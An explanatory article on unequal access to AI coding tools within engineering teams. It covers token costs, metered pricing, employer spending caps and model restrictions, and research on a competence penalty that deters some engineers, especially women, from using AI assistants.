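# Unequal access to AI coding tools and two-tier engineering teams

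## AI coding tools, tokens and the argument that teams are splitting

AI coding tools are programs that use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write and change software. The first widely used one appeared in 2022 and could do little more than finish code an engineer had started to type. Current tools can carry out a whole task alone. Engineers on the same team often have different tools or use them differently. One may use an expensive model all day on the company's account, another may have a cheaper model with a monthly limit, and a third may have full access but rarely use it. Some engineering managers and writers argue that these differences are widening the gaps in what engineers produce, and that teams are splitting into two lasting groups as a result.

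### From code to release

An engineer writes code in plain-text files, usually in a specialised editor called an integrated development environment (IDE). The engineer records each set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which the team can undo later. Engineers work on separate branches of the code so that their changes don't interfere with each other's. When a piece of work is ready, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the branch into the shared version. Colleagues read the changes, may ask for corrections, and then merge them. From time to time, the team packages the merged code under a version number and delivers it to users as a release.

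*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats these steps as a hierarchy. Each stage takes the output of the stage below and adds more effort through checking, coordination and design decisions. An engineer who writes code twice as fast will not release twice as much software if reviewers work at the same speed as before. A tool's effect on how much software is released therefore depends a good deal on which stages it can help with.

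### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete reaches only the lowest stage. GitHub, the site where many teams store and review their code, launched Copilot in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next few lines based on what the engineer was typing. The engineer could accept or ignore the suggestions, and still put together every file and commit.

Coding agents arrived in early 2025. With a synchronous agent, the engineer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The engineer watches, approves or rejects the edits, and remains responsible for what goes into the shared code. Some of these agents are built into the editor, as in Cursor. Engineers use others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in a separate window or on the command line.

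An asynchronous agent works without the engineer watching. GitHub released one in May 2025. An engineer assigns it an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature), just as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a rented cloud machine, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the engineer that there is something to review. According to Demirer and colleagues, people still review and release the code.

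The two kinds of agent overlap. Claude Code and Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the engineer delegates and how closely they supervise it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses only two categories, assistants inside the editor and agents that work on their own. For studying unequal teams, a useful measure is how much one person can delegate at a time. Engineers can use autocomplete only while they are at the keyboard, but they can run several asynchronous agents at once, limited by how much output they can review and pay for.

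### Tokens, and why agents cost so much

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a fragment of a word, and vendors charge by the token. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use*, a New York Times column from March 2026, reports that a student drafting and revising an essay with a chatbot may use 10,000 tokens. It also cites an estimate by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, that one coding agent running continuously can use 700 million in a week.

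Most of that difference comes from rereading. Autocomplete sends the model some nearby code and gets a few lines back. An agent works in rounds. In each round it carries out a step chosen by the model (opening a file, say, or running a test), adds the result to the record of the session, and sends the whole record back to the model to get the next step. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 rounds, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total, because it read 2,000 in the first round, 4,000 in the second and so on. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total.

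*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' token use on 500 real issues from GitHub projects, with eight models and four runs per issue. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, and the extra tokens were overwhelmingly input, meaning text the model reads. The study did not compare agents with autocomplete. Vendors reduce the cost of input by caching text the model has already processed and charging much less when the agent sends it again. Even at this lower rate, cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model whose costs the paper broke down this way.

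A sample session in Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a guide for Claude Code users, follows the same pattern. The model wrote 5,300 tokens, read about 51,000 tokens of new input and reread 940,000 from the cache, at an estimated cost of $0.55.

The choice of model then multiplies everything. OpenAI bills business customers in credits, and its formula is simple:

credits = (new input × input rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate)

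with the token counts in millions. On its November 2026 rate card the three rates are 200, 10 and 1,000 credits for the model GPT-6.2 Astra, and 2.5, 0.25 and 12.5 for the small model GPT-6 Luna. Put the token counts from Anthropic's sample session through that formula and Astra comes to about 25 credits and Luna to 0.43, a ratio of nearly sixty. In practice two models would not use the same number of tokens on the same job, so this is a comparison of prices only. But it does show how far apart two engineers' bills can be when they do similar work with different models.

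Bills are also hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same issue four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times the tokens of another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents spent more of their effort reopening and re-editing the same files. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were too low and correlated only loosely with actual use (0.39 at best). An engineer with a fixed allowance therefore can't really know in advance whether a task will fit inside it.

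AI coding tools cost a moderate amount for a typical user, but spending varies widely between companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code costs large organisations an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and that nine in ten users stay below $30 a day. OpenAI estimates $100 to $200 a month for Codex. Gergely Orosz talked to people at 15 companies in spring 2026 for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. At one financial technology firm, some developers were spending $500 a day on Claude Code. A games studio of about the same size had not rolled the tool out because $200 a month per developer seemed too much.

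### From flat fees to metered use

Employers had mostly bought these tools like other office software, at a flat monthly fee for each user's licence, or seat. That pricing stopped working once the tools included agents. Before June 2026, a GitHub Copilot customer could pay the same for a quick question as for an autonomous session of several hours, and GitHub covered much of the difference. *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026), published by LeadDev for engineering managers, cites internal documents suggesting that the cost of serving Copilot's customers nearly doubled between January and April.

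GitHub (2026) called Copilot's old pricing "no longer sustainable" and replaced it on June 1. Company seats still cost $19 or $39 a month, but they now come with credits worth the same amount, which agents use up token by token. Autocomplete suggestions use no credits. GitHub also stopped letting users switch to a cheaper model after reaching their monthly quota, so once a company's credits run out, it must pay for more or let the work stop. If a Copilot user's agents cost what Anthropic reports as the average for Claude Code, $19 would last about a day and a half.

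Anthropic went further by moving its large customers from fixed subscriptions to payment by the token with a monthly spending commitment, as *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee now covers access but no usage, and customers with older seats that include usage lose them when they renew.

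OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) announced Codex seats with no fixed fee, billed only by token use. In June, OpenAI stopped offering new seats of this kind on its Business plan, whose standard seats include some Codex use. Individual Claude subscriptions also still include usage. Pricing for large employers is moving toward metering, but some flat fees remain.

The change from flat fees to metering matters for inequality because it gives managers a reason to limit use. Within the limits of a flat plan, an engineer who runs agents all day costs the company no more than one who never logs in. With metering, every hour of agent work adds to the bill, and somebody can refuse to pay for it. On some of Anthropic's plans, the whole organisation draws on one balance of prepaid credits, and if a few heavy users empty it, everyone stops until an administrator buys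 more. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* also describes a display that shows administrators how many people are currently locked out by a spending limit, and the "member-days lost" to such limits over the month. Those people are locked out even though their employer has already bought the tool. Large companies have begun to cap employees' use, according to The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* ("tokenmaxxing" is slang for running up one's token count, often to look productive). One finance company told Orosz that its engineers were exhausting $100 limits within three to five working days.

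### The argument in four premises

The worry about split teams is older than the scramble over budgets, and one common version of it has little to do with money. In *The team that split in half without anyone noticing*, the blogger rlsutter blames managers who let some engineers adopt AI and others not, with no shared standards, no training and no change in how they evaluate work. The result is "a two-tier team by neglect", in which the adopters pull ahead. The engineering leaders in LeadDev's *Stop throwing AI at developers and hoping for magic* (2026) describe a similar split between teams, some of which report dramatic gains while others struggle to write a basic prompt.

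A second version of the argument is about unequal resources. In LeadDev's report on the paper "Agentic Inequality", co-author Sharp distinguishes three differences between people: whether they have an agent at all, how capable it is, and how many they can run. Sharp thinks this is a new kind of inequality, because someone with many agents has something closer to a workforce than a tool.

Both versions need the same four premises:

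1. Access, use or skill differs systematically among engineers in one organisation.
2. The tools substantially raise the output of the engineers who use them.
3. The tools do not cancel that advantage by helping weaker engineers more.
4. The resulting difference lasts, and it changes who gets work, reward and promotion.

The first premise is easy to satisfy because of its "or". It can hold even when everyone has the same licence, if half the team never learned to use the tools. Evidence from inside ordinary companies that engineers have similar allowances, use them to a similar extent and get similar results from similar prompts would refute it. The premise would also fail if the differences were large but temporary, for example if a heavy user in March had become a light user by June. "Systematically" has to mean that the differences have a stable cause, such as seniority, the team's budget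 or a person's habits.

Controlled trials would count against the argument if they found that engineers with the tools finished no more work than engineers without them, or only a few per cent more. Gains that shrink before they reach users would also count against it. Demirer and colleagues, for instance, estimate that all three generations together raise commits by 180% but releases by 30%, so anyone defending the second premise has to say which of those increases should matter to a team.

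The third premise is about who gains most, and it depends on the first. For example, one engineer might finish ten changes a month and another five, and a tool might raise the stronger one's output by 20% and the weaker one's by 60%. If both have the tool, they finish twelve and eight, and the gap narrows from five changes to four. If only the stronger engineer has it, they finish twelve and five, and the gap grows to seven. A tool that helps weaker engineers more can therefore still widen the gap if mostly stronger engineers use it. Refuting the premise would require showing both that weaker engineers gain more and that they use the tools enough for the gain to count.

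The fourth premise joins two claims, and either could fail. Late starters may catch up within a few months of getting a licence or some training, in which case there was a lag and no second tier. Or the difference may persist, but managers may go on handing out interesting projects and promotions much as before. However, some employers reward the use of AI directly. The Star's column reports that managers at Meta and Shopify have started to factor it into performance reviews, and the engineer at Orosz's financial technology firm said that this year's review had rated developers on how well they used AI. Where that happens, an engineer with a small token budget can fall behind in the ratings whether or not the tools make anyone more productive, so a trial that found no productivity gain would not be enough to rule out a split.

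## What access means and how employers ration it

Engineers in one organisation can differ in access, use or skill, and access is the one their employer decides. Access has four parts. A licence lets an engineer open a tool. The model class is the range of models the engineer can run in it, from small, cheap ones to the most capable. The token budget is how many tokens the engineer, team or project may use. Permission covers which code the engineer may use the tool on, in which role and from which country.

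Employers change the model, the usage allowance and the offices covered separately. A company can truthfully announce that every engineer has Claude Code while some of them run it on a weaker model, use up their allowance in the first week of the month, or work in an office that the vendor's contract doesn't cover.

### One kind of access without another

Microsoft began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences six months after granting them, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft And Uber AI Bills Mount*, which credits The Verge. The company directed its engineers to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, which it owns.

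At the end of June 2026, an engineer at the bank Citi could have an AI coding tool and credits to spend on it, but could use only the weaker models. Citi had disabled Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on June 24. In an email to staff, it attributed most of the rise in consumption to these models. It had already been steering people toward GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and writing code, and toward Claude Sonnet 4.6 for thinking about software architecture. Nolan (2026), in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, relays this account from 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, which drew on leaked emails, chats and dashboards from half a dozen companies.

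A large American aerospace and defence manufacturer has similarly turned off Claude Opus 4.8 for its staff, according to *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). The article, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis at the end of June, is based on conversations with more than 50 corporate customers. Other employers keep the strong model available but change the default. A travel technology company in the same article switched everyone's default from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet. At a large software company in Gergely Orosz's interviews, engineers who prefer Opus have to select it again every time they start the tool. Changing the default doesn't reduce anyone's access, but it can change use a good deal. Another company Orosz covered cut its costs by 30% this way. One e-commerce company instead forbids its developers to code with anything weaker than Opus 4.7, because a small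 error that reaches users can lead to hours of work.

Goldman Sachs restricted access to coding tools while still letting traders use the models behind them. In October 2026 the bank updated its internal guidance to reserve Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools, previously open to bankers, mainly for engineers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *高盛收紧Claude Code等AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Some traders had been using the tools to monitor client trades and simulate market changes, and they were unhappy with the new guidance. They can still put questions to Anthropic's models through the bank's own assistant, which also runs models from OpenAI and Google, but they can't have Claude Code write and run a program. The "strats", who work between trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept the coding tools. A spokesperson said the bank uses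 trials to decide who should have which tools in the long run, weighing productivity against risk.

Goldman had already restricted access in a different way, by location. In April, Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says* reported that staff in Hong Kong could no longer use Claude through the bank's internal platform, though Gemini and ChatGPT still worked. The Financial Times, which broke the story, attributed this to a strict reading of Goldman's contract with Anthropic. Claude's main users in that office had been software engineers writing code, according to a blog post by Enterprise DNA, a training company. Two Goldman engineers with the same job could therefore have had access to different models because one worked in Hong Kong, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

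Governments can also restrict access. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reported that in June the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, the Mythos tier. An American company that used those models and had engineers abroad would have had its team split by nationality or location, whatever its managers wanted.

Much less is public about whether employers restrict access by type of code. The aerospace manufacturer turned off Opus because it thought the model unnecessary, and Huang and colleagues do not mention secrecy. They also found asset managers, regional banks and car-finance firms whose analysts and data scientists could use only what came with Microsoft's platform, but those limits applied to the whole company. Journalists have published little about contractors, or about engineers who work on classified code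 beside colleagues who don't. Teams like these could plausibly have a lasting split, but at the end of 2026 there is not enough evidence to say how common that is.

### From open use to caps

At the start of 2026, many large employers wanted their staff to use as much AI as possible, and some ranked employees by token use. Huang and colleagues report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, and that one person used about 280 billion of them. Ege Erdil estimates that one coding agent uses 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, it would take more than ninety agents running continuously to match that person's use.

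Budgets set the year before could not cover this. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. HCAMag's *AI tokens are exposing what companies got wrong about adoption* reported that ServiceNow, a business software company, used up its annual token allocation before midyear, and that Meta warned roughly 6,000 staff that it was on course to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on May 19 that many companies were already going through their annual token budgets, "and it's only May". The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI*, a Bloomberg article, quotes his remark and adds that even Google's own AI researchers sometimes have to queue for computing power.

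Uber's cap, which became public in early June, gives each employee a separate limit of $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, such as Cursor or Claude Code. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, Willison (2026) calculates that someone who uses two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States. Huang and colleagues describe the limit as $1,500 per employee, without mentioning that it applies per tool, and add that Uber approves requests to exceed it case by case.

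The ceiling is high. Anthropic estimates that average use of Claude Code costs $150 to $250 a month, between a tenth and a sixth of the limit. Willison estimates that he uses about $1,000 a month with each of two vendors and notes that he would have $500 to spare on each. But some engineers would hit the limit. Microsoft found that some of its engineers were spending between $500 and $2,000 a month on Claude Code alone, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

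Other companies followed in the same month. The Information reported that AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta was limiting what staff could spend with Anthropic and other providers. Walmart capped use of its in-house agent. Adobe ended unlimited access to Claude. At one company in 404 Media's leaked material, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

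A second round came in the autumn. From October 1 the consulting firm Accenture pays centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month, according to an internal announcement obtained by Cox (2026) in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*. Employees who want more have to find a project or team willing to pay for it. A Premium plan comes with $250 of use a week, but many employees don't have one. One employee, whose usage was running above $500 a month, tried to upgrade and found the option blocked. Another, who was using Claude Code to build a product for several clients, put their usage at $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture also warned in the announcement that it reviews licences periodically and may reassign them, and one employee wrote that they had already lost theirs.

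Accenture disputes that this is a cap. According to Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, the company told Forbes that reports of "a firm limit" on people's monthly access were incorrect and that the $29 had only illustrated one part of how it funds the tools. Both accounts can be true, because staff can go beyond $29 if a project will pay, but their token budget then depends on the project. An engineer on a well-funded client contract may notice no change, while a colleague with the same grade and licence, working on something no client pays for, may have only $29. One large American airline has gone further. Huang and colleagues report that it has no general allowance and sets aside part of each project's expected revenue for tokens, alongside travel and contractors' fees.

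The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) provides the broadest collection of figures in *AI 資源成企業新地位象徵 員工存取權限劃分職場階級*, a November report on AI access as a new mark of status at work. Company caps in the report range from $20 to $2,000 a month and usually vary by department, type of job and seniority. Match Group, which owns dating apps, gives its engineers about $600 a month on average, four times what its non-technical staff get. According to a Bloomberg story cited in the report, Apple cut some engineers' allowance from $300 to $200 a day and plans to cut it further. Apple employees outside engineering get $100 a day, which the company is considering cutting to $25.

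The table lists the limits that have definite figures. Even after the cut, Apple's daily allowance comes to about $4,200 over a month of 21 working days, far above most of the other limits.

| Employer | Limit | Applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $200 a day (was $300) | Some engineers | 何 |
| Apple | $100 a day | Staff outside engineering | 何 |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | Employees | Huang and colleagues |
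| Uber | $1,500 a month per agentic coding tool | All employees | Willison |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 a month for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for seniors | Developers and data scientists | Huang and colleagues |
| Match Group | About $600 a month on average | Engineers | 何 |
| Pharmaceutical company | $500 a month | Employees | Huang and colleagues |
| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | Employees | Huang and colleagues |
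| Travel technology company | $200 a month by default, up to tens of thousands | Set by seniority and role | Huang and colleagues |
| Accenture | $29 a month centrally, the rest from projects | Many Claude users | Cox |

These figures come from leaks, anonymous interviews and company spokespeople. Some are hard limits, while others are only the point at which a manager gets an alert. An engineer with $250 at the aerospace company and one with $2,000 at Stripe have very different access, but they don't work together, so the rows that show two groups inside one company matter more to the argument about split teams.

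### What companies actually spend

Spending data show how much AI employees actually use, which may be less than their cap allows. The best public series comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses and so sees what its customers pay. Huang and colleagues report that the median Ramp customer spends $136 per employee per year on AI. A customer at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300, and one at the 99th almost $90,000, more than 600 times the median. Ramp's customers are keener on technology than most businesses, so the typical company elsewhere probably spends less. The estimate for the median Fortune 500 company is well under $100.

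Spending has kept rising during a year in which companies imposed caps. According to 何, Ramp's average per employee rose from $5 in September 2025 to $15 in September 2026, while the top 1% of companies went from about $2,500 to more than $9,500. The report gives no period for these amounts, but they fit Ramp's other figures only if they are monthly. The $15 also looks like a median rather than an average, because if one company in a hundred spends $9,500 per employee, those companies alone would bring the simple average across companies to $95. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Ramp had put the heaviest spenders at around $7,500 a month in June, so spending at the top kept rising regardless of what Uber and Citi were doing.

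Access is greatest at the companies that build the models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a researcher would pass Uber's monthly limit for one tool before the end of the first day. Over 21 working days, the total is about $50,000, roughly what Huang and colleagues estimate Meta spends on each employee in a year. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers run experiments that few product engineers would need, so this isn't a fair target for an ordinary team. It does show that a skilled person can find a use for far more tokens than most of the caps in the table allow.

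All of these numbers compare companies. They are good evidence that access depends heavily on who employs you, but they can't show how a company's spending is divided among its own engineers. A rough calculation is possible for the travel technology company, which has 1,500 employees, 800 of them engineers, and spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. If all 1,500 used their full default limit of $200 a month, the bill would be $3.6 million a year. So if the total covers only staff use of these tools, around $6 million must come from people whose limits the company has raised.

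### The same cap on different work

An equal allowance looks like equal access, and in dollars it is. But engineers want to get tasks done, and tasks differ in cost:

tasks delegated = the smaller of (tasks wanted) and (cap ÷ cost per task)

Suppose two engineers each want to hand 100 tasks a month to an agent, and both have the aerospace manufacturer's $250 cap. One works on a small, tidy service where a task costs $1, so all 100 tasks cost $100. The other maintains a large old system where the agent has to read far more code and a task costs $6, so this engineer has to stop after 41 tasks. Raising the cap to $600 would help only the second engineer, who could then finish all 100.

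The costs in this example are realistic. Anthropic's sample session cost $0.55, while a developer in AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due* reported paying more than $6 for a single request on a large project. At the aerospace company, some heavy users spent the $250 in four days. Uber's limit applies to each tool, so an engineer who is comfortable switching between Cursor and Claude Code has $3,000 a month, while one whose work depends on a single tool has $1,500.

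People who run short can switch to a cheaper model, so a tight budget leads to a difference in model class. An engineer with a tight budget has to save the best model for the hardest problems, while a colleague with a larger one can use it all month. Employees also work around the limit by using tools that don't count against the allowance, such as the standard chatbot available to companies with a Microsoft 365 Enterprise subscription. Huang and colleagues found people drafting their ideas in that chatbot before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex.

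Whether this amounts to a systematic difference in access depends on how the company assigns work. If the same person maintains the old system for years, the cap holds that person back for years, and the first premise is satisfied even though the rule treats everyone alike. If engineers rotate, each one is short of tokens only during that assignment. Some companies adjust budgets to the work. Among those with flexible budgets, Huang and colleagues repeatedly found that data scientists had the largest allowances, because their datasets use more tokens. The unequal budget may be fairer in that case, and comparing people's allowances in dollars would be misleading.

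Uber and the aerospace manufacturer both let employees ask for more than the official limit. That helps the engineer with the $6 tasks if the engineer asks and the manager agrees. Two people with the same limit can end up with different budgets because one is more confident about asking or has a more sympathetic boss. I know of no company that has published who asks and whose requests are approved.

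### A pool that heavy users drain

The alternative to individual caps is a shared balance. The finance company in Orosz's interviews whose engineers kept exhausting their $100 limits was working with Cursor on one. Pooling lets heavy users spend money that light users would have left unspent, but it can also leave light users with nothing.

A company with 100 Copilot seats at $19 each gets $1,900 of shared credits a month. If ten engineers in the product department run agents and each use $150, the low end of Anthropic's average for Claude Code, they use $1,500 and leave $400 for the other ninety people, or less than $4.50 each. Unless the company pays for more, agents stop for everyone once the pool is empty. Autocomplete still works because it uses no credits, so for the rest of the month the team has the kind of tool it had in 2022.

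GitHub's *Cost centers now support AI credit pools* (2026) acknowledges that, without a control, one department can spend credits that another department's licences paid for, because included credits are pooled across the whole company. Since late June, a company can limit each department to the credits from its own licences and choose whether to block further use or pay extra for it. In the example, if the product department holds 50 of the 100 seats, it could draw at most $950 from the pool, and the rest of the company would keep its half. The department's ten heavy users could still use all $950 and leave nothing for their forty colleagues. To prevent this, the company also has to set budgets for individual users, which GitHub offers separately.

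Citi also had a shared pool. The bank explained in its email, according to Nolan, that people with heavier AI workflows draw more from the pool, and it responded by removing the most expensive models for everyone. An engineer who used Opus twice a month for a difficult design problem would have lost it along with colleagues who used it all day.

Under a pool of shared credits, every engineer has the same right to the tool, but how much they can use it depends on how early in the month they start and how much their colleagues use it. This makes usage records hard to interpret. An engineer who turns to the agent in the fourth week and finds the credits gone will look like a light user in the logs, as will someone who didn't want the tool, so a manager could easily mistake a shortage of access for a lack of interest.

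### Whom the caps divide

Rationing may matter less than the headlines suggest. Huang and colleagues call the widely reported responses at Meta and Uber overstated. They blame poor incentives and lax oversight at those companies, and didn't find the same problems elsewhere. At many of the organisations they talked to, most employees stay far below their limit. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue to investors, and it recruited many of its interviewees at a conference run by Databricks, a data and AI company, so its sample probably leans toward enthusiastic buyers. It also published before the autumn cuts at Accenture, Apple and Goldman. But its central observation is believable and fits Anthropic's figures for typical use. If most employees never reach their cap, the cap can't explain the differences between them.

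The same article confirms that budgets had become normal, and most of the companies in it impose a hard cap. It disputes the story of runaway spending and panic, but a company can ration access without panicking.

Many employers weren't rationing AI tools when reporters asked. Around half of Orosz's 15 companies had decided in the spring to let spending rise and start measuring the results. One startup had gone from spending about $200 to $3,000 a month on each of its seven developers and had no plans to slow down. In June an engineering leader at Databricks said its engineers still had no limit, according to The Next Web. An executive in JPMorgan's payments division told Semafor (*AI token costs are exceeding some employees' salaries*) that the bank monitors its costs but has no companywide effort to ration AI, even though some employees there spend more on tokens than they earn.

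Companies without a cap can still give their staff little access. Huang and colleagues found that some companies without one were getting enough extra work from employees to justify the bill, while others had tools so restricted that nobody could spend much. An analyst with unlimited use of a basic chatbot, for example, has much less access than an Uber engineer limited to $1,500.

Where caps treat employees differently, they mostly do so by department. Goldman distinguishes traders from engineers, and Match Group and Apple give more to engineering than to other staff. Lydia Wu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said companies are creating "haves and have-nots". She was describing whole teams, with those that bring in revenue, such as research and development, getting more than cost centres such as finance. Accenture's thinking in June was similar. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox,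 2026) reported that the head of its strategy for AI agents said in a leaked meeting that internal data showed non-engineers driving token use. ITPro's *What we're seeing right now is just rapid escalation* reported that the firm wanted to curb trivial tasks, such as turning PDFs into slides, while leaving engineers plenty of tokens. In all of these cases software engineers are the favoured group. A finance department may have good reason to complain, but these differences don't separate engineers on the same team.

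There are exceptions, and they bear most directly on the argument. Apple's cut applied to some engineers, who aren't identified in the reports. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, said in one article that the company rewards employees who create great value with "unlimited tokens". Recruiters and executives in the same article describe top engineers who won't take a job without their preferred tool and the freedom to use tokens as they like, and candidates who ask for a team budget of hundreds of dollars a day. An engineer hired on such terms could work on the same team as one with the standard allowance.

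The clearest example is the cybersecurity company in the table, where juniors get $800 a month and more senior staff get two to five times as much. The travel technology company also raises limits according to seniority and role. If senior engineers already produce more, these rules give larger budgets to the people who are ahead, so a tool that helps weaker engineers more can still widen the gap. The difference in limits may not matter much at the cybersecurity company, because $800 is more than three times the top of Anthropic's range for average monthly use. Most juniors there would probably never reach the limit, and those who did would only have to talk to their manager.

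## Why engineers with the same tools use them unequally

Most engineers never reach their spending caps, yet they use AI very unequally. The clearest evidence comes from a large Chinese technology company that gave its engineers the same AI coding assistant. At the end of 2024, after a year of promotion, more than half had never used it.

### An assistant on every work device

*Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (Gai, Hou and Tu, 2025) examines the usage records of 28,698 full-time software engineers at one company. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the company had removed most of the usual obstacles to using its AI coding assistant. It installed the assistant on every work device and built it into the normal coding tools, where engineers could turn it on with one click. The company's internal tests had shown productivity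 gains of up to 30%.

After twelve months, 41% of the engineers had used the assistant at least once. Among men, the share rose from 9% in the first month to 43% at the end of the year. Among women, it rose from 5% to 31%, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 12. Age mattered less, with engineers aged 32 and over 3 to 5 points behind their younger colleagues.

That gap grew in percentage points, which tends to happen when a tool spreads from almost nobody to nearly half the staff, even if the slower group is only a little late. Men were 1.8 times as likely as women to have tried the assistant after one month and 1.4 times as likely after twelve, so the gap shrank in relative terms. But women also fell further behind in time. If both rates rose in straight lines, women reached 9% adoption less than two months after men did, and 31% about four months after them. One year of data can't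 show whether women caught up later.

Having tried the assistant once does not mean an engineer uses it much. Among engineers who had tried it, the median woman sent 222 prompts and copied 15 lines of its code, while the median man sent 327 and copied 34. Younger users sent more prompts than older ones (424 against 240) and copied more lines (41 against 24). These differences are much smaller than the variation within each group. Even the median man copied less than a page of code from the chat, though copied lines may not include suggestions that engineers accepted while typing.

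The assistant resembled GitHub Copilot and mainly completed or generated short pieces of code, so the study covers autocomplete tools and supports only indirect conclusions about agents.

### A lower rating for the same code

Gai told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that women at the company didn't object to the assistant and felt it made them more productive, but still didn't use it. She and her co-authors argue that engineers avoid AI to protect their reputations, because using a tool can suggest that they couldn't have done the work without it. They call the resulting lower rating a competence penalty, which matters in a job where promotion depends on looking capable.

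To test whether the penalty exists, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,026 engineers, half of them women. Every participant reviewed the same Python code. Only the description of its author varied, by gender and by whether the author had used AI. Participants then rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale. Authors described as working without AI averaged 6.80, while those described as using it averaged 6.18, or 9% lower. Ratings of the code itself barely differed, at 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it.

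The size of the penalty depended heavily on who wrote the code and who judged it. The table gives the results that Çıtak reports.

| Raters | Authors | Fall in competence rating when AI helped |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.62 points |
| All | Men | 0.41 points |
| All | Women | 0.83 points |
| Engineers who use AI | All | No significant change |
| Engineers who don't use AI | All | 0.90 points |
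| Men who don't use AI | Women | 1.79 points |

Women's competence ratings fell twice as much as men's for using the same tool on the same code. The figures show that men's ratings fell too, although Gai told HR Reporter that they don't fall at all. Reviewers estimated that women had contributed 35% of their AI-assisted work and men 40%, but this difference did not account for women's lower competence ratings.

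The evidence about age is weaker. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that the penalty was also more severe for older workers. According to Çıtak, however, the experiment varied the author's sex and use of AI, but not age. Çıtak's evidence about age comes from a separate survey, in which older engineers expected a larger penalty.

Only non-users penalized colleagues for using the tool, so low use could sustain itself. If most of your colleagues have never tried it, they may lose some respect for you if you use it, so you hold back and remain one more non-user to judge the next person. At a company where 59% had never used the assistant, most engineers would have had non-users reviewing their work.

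### How much the fear of a penalty explains

Even if engineers are penalized for using AI, that may not be the main reason some avoid it. In the third part of their research, Gai, Hou and Tu asked 919 engineers to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding if the manager knew they used AI. Among those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those who scored above 4.

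Few engineers were very worried, however. Women scored 1.96 on average and men 1.75, both near the bottom of the scale. Some arithmetic shows how little a difference of that size can explain. In the researchers' model, each extra point of expected penalty lowers the logarithm of the odds of adoption by 0.27, so the difference between women and men lowers it by:

0.27 × (1.96 − 1.75) ≈ 0.057

That lowers the rate of trying the assistant from 43%, the figure for men, to about 41.6%. Fear of being marked down by a manager, as the survey measured it, would therefore account for about 1.4 of the 12 percentage points between men and women. The calculation is rough because it combines two groups of engineers, and because the survey question covered only managers while the experiment was about fellow engineers. People may also be reluctant to admit to this worry, but most of the gap still needs another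 explanation.

The causation could also be reversed. Someone who has decided for other reasons not to use AI may come to believe that managers disapprove of it.

A later experiment suggests that the penalty fades once nearly everyone uses AI. In late 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each. Each piece had a junior (Level 1) or very senior (Principal) author and a note on whether AI had helped. Almost 98% of the reviewers used AI to write code themselves. Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on how they rated the author's competence, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in China. They did, however, rate junior authors lower than senior ones for identical code.

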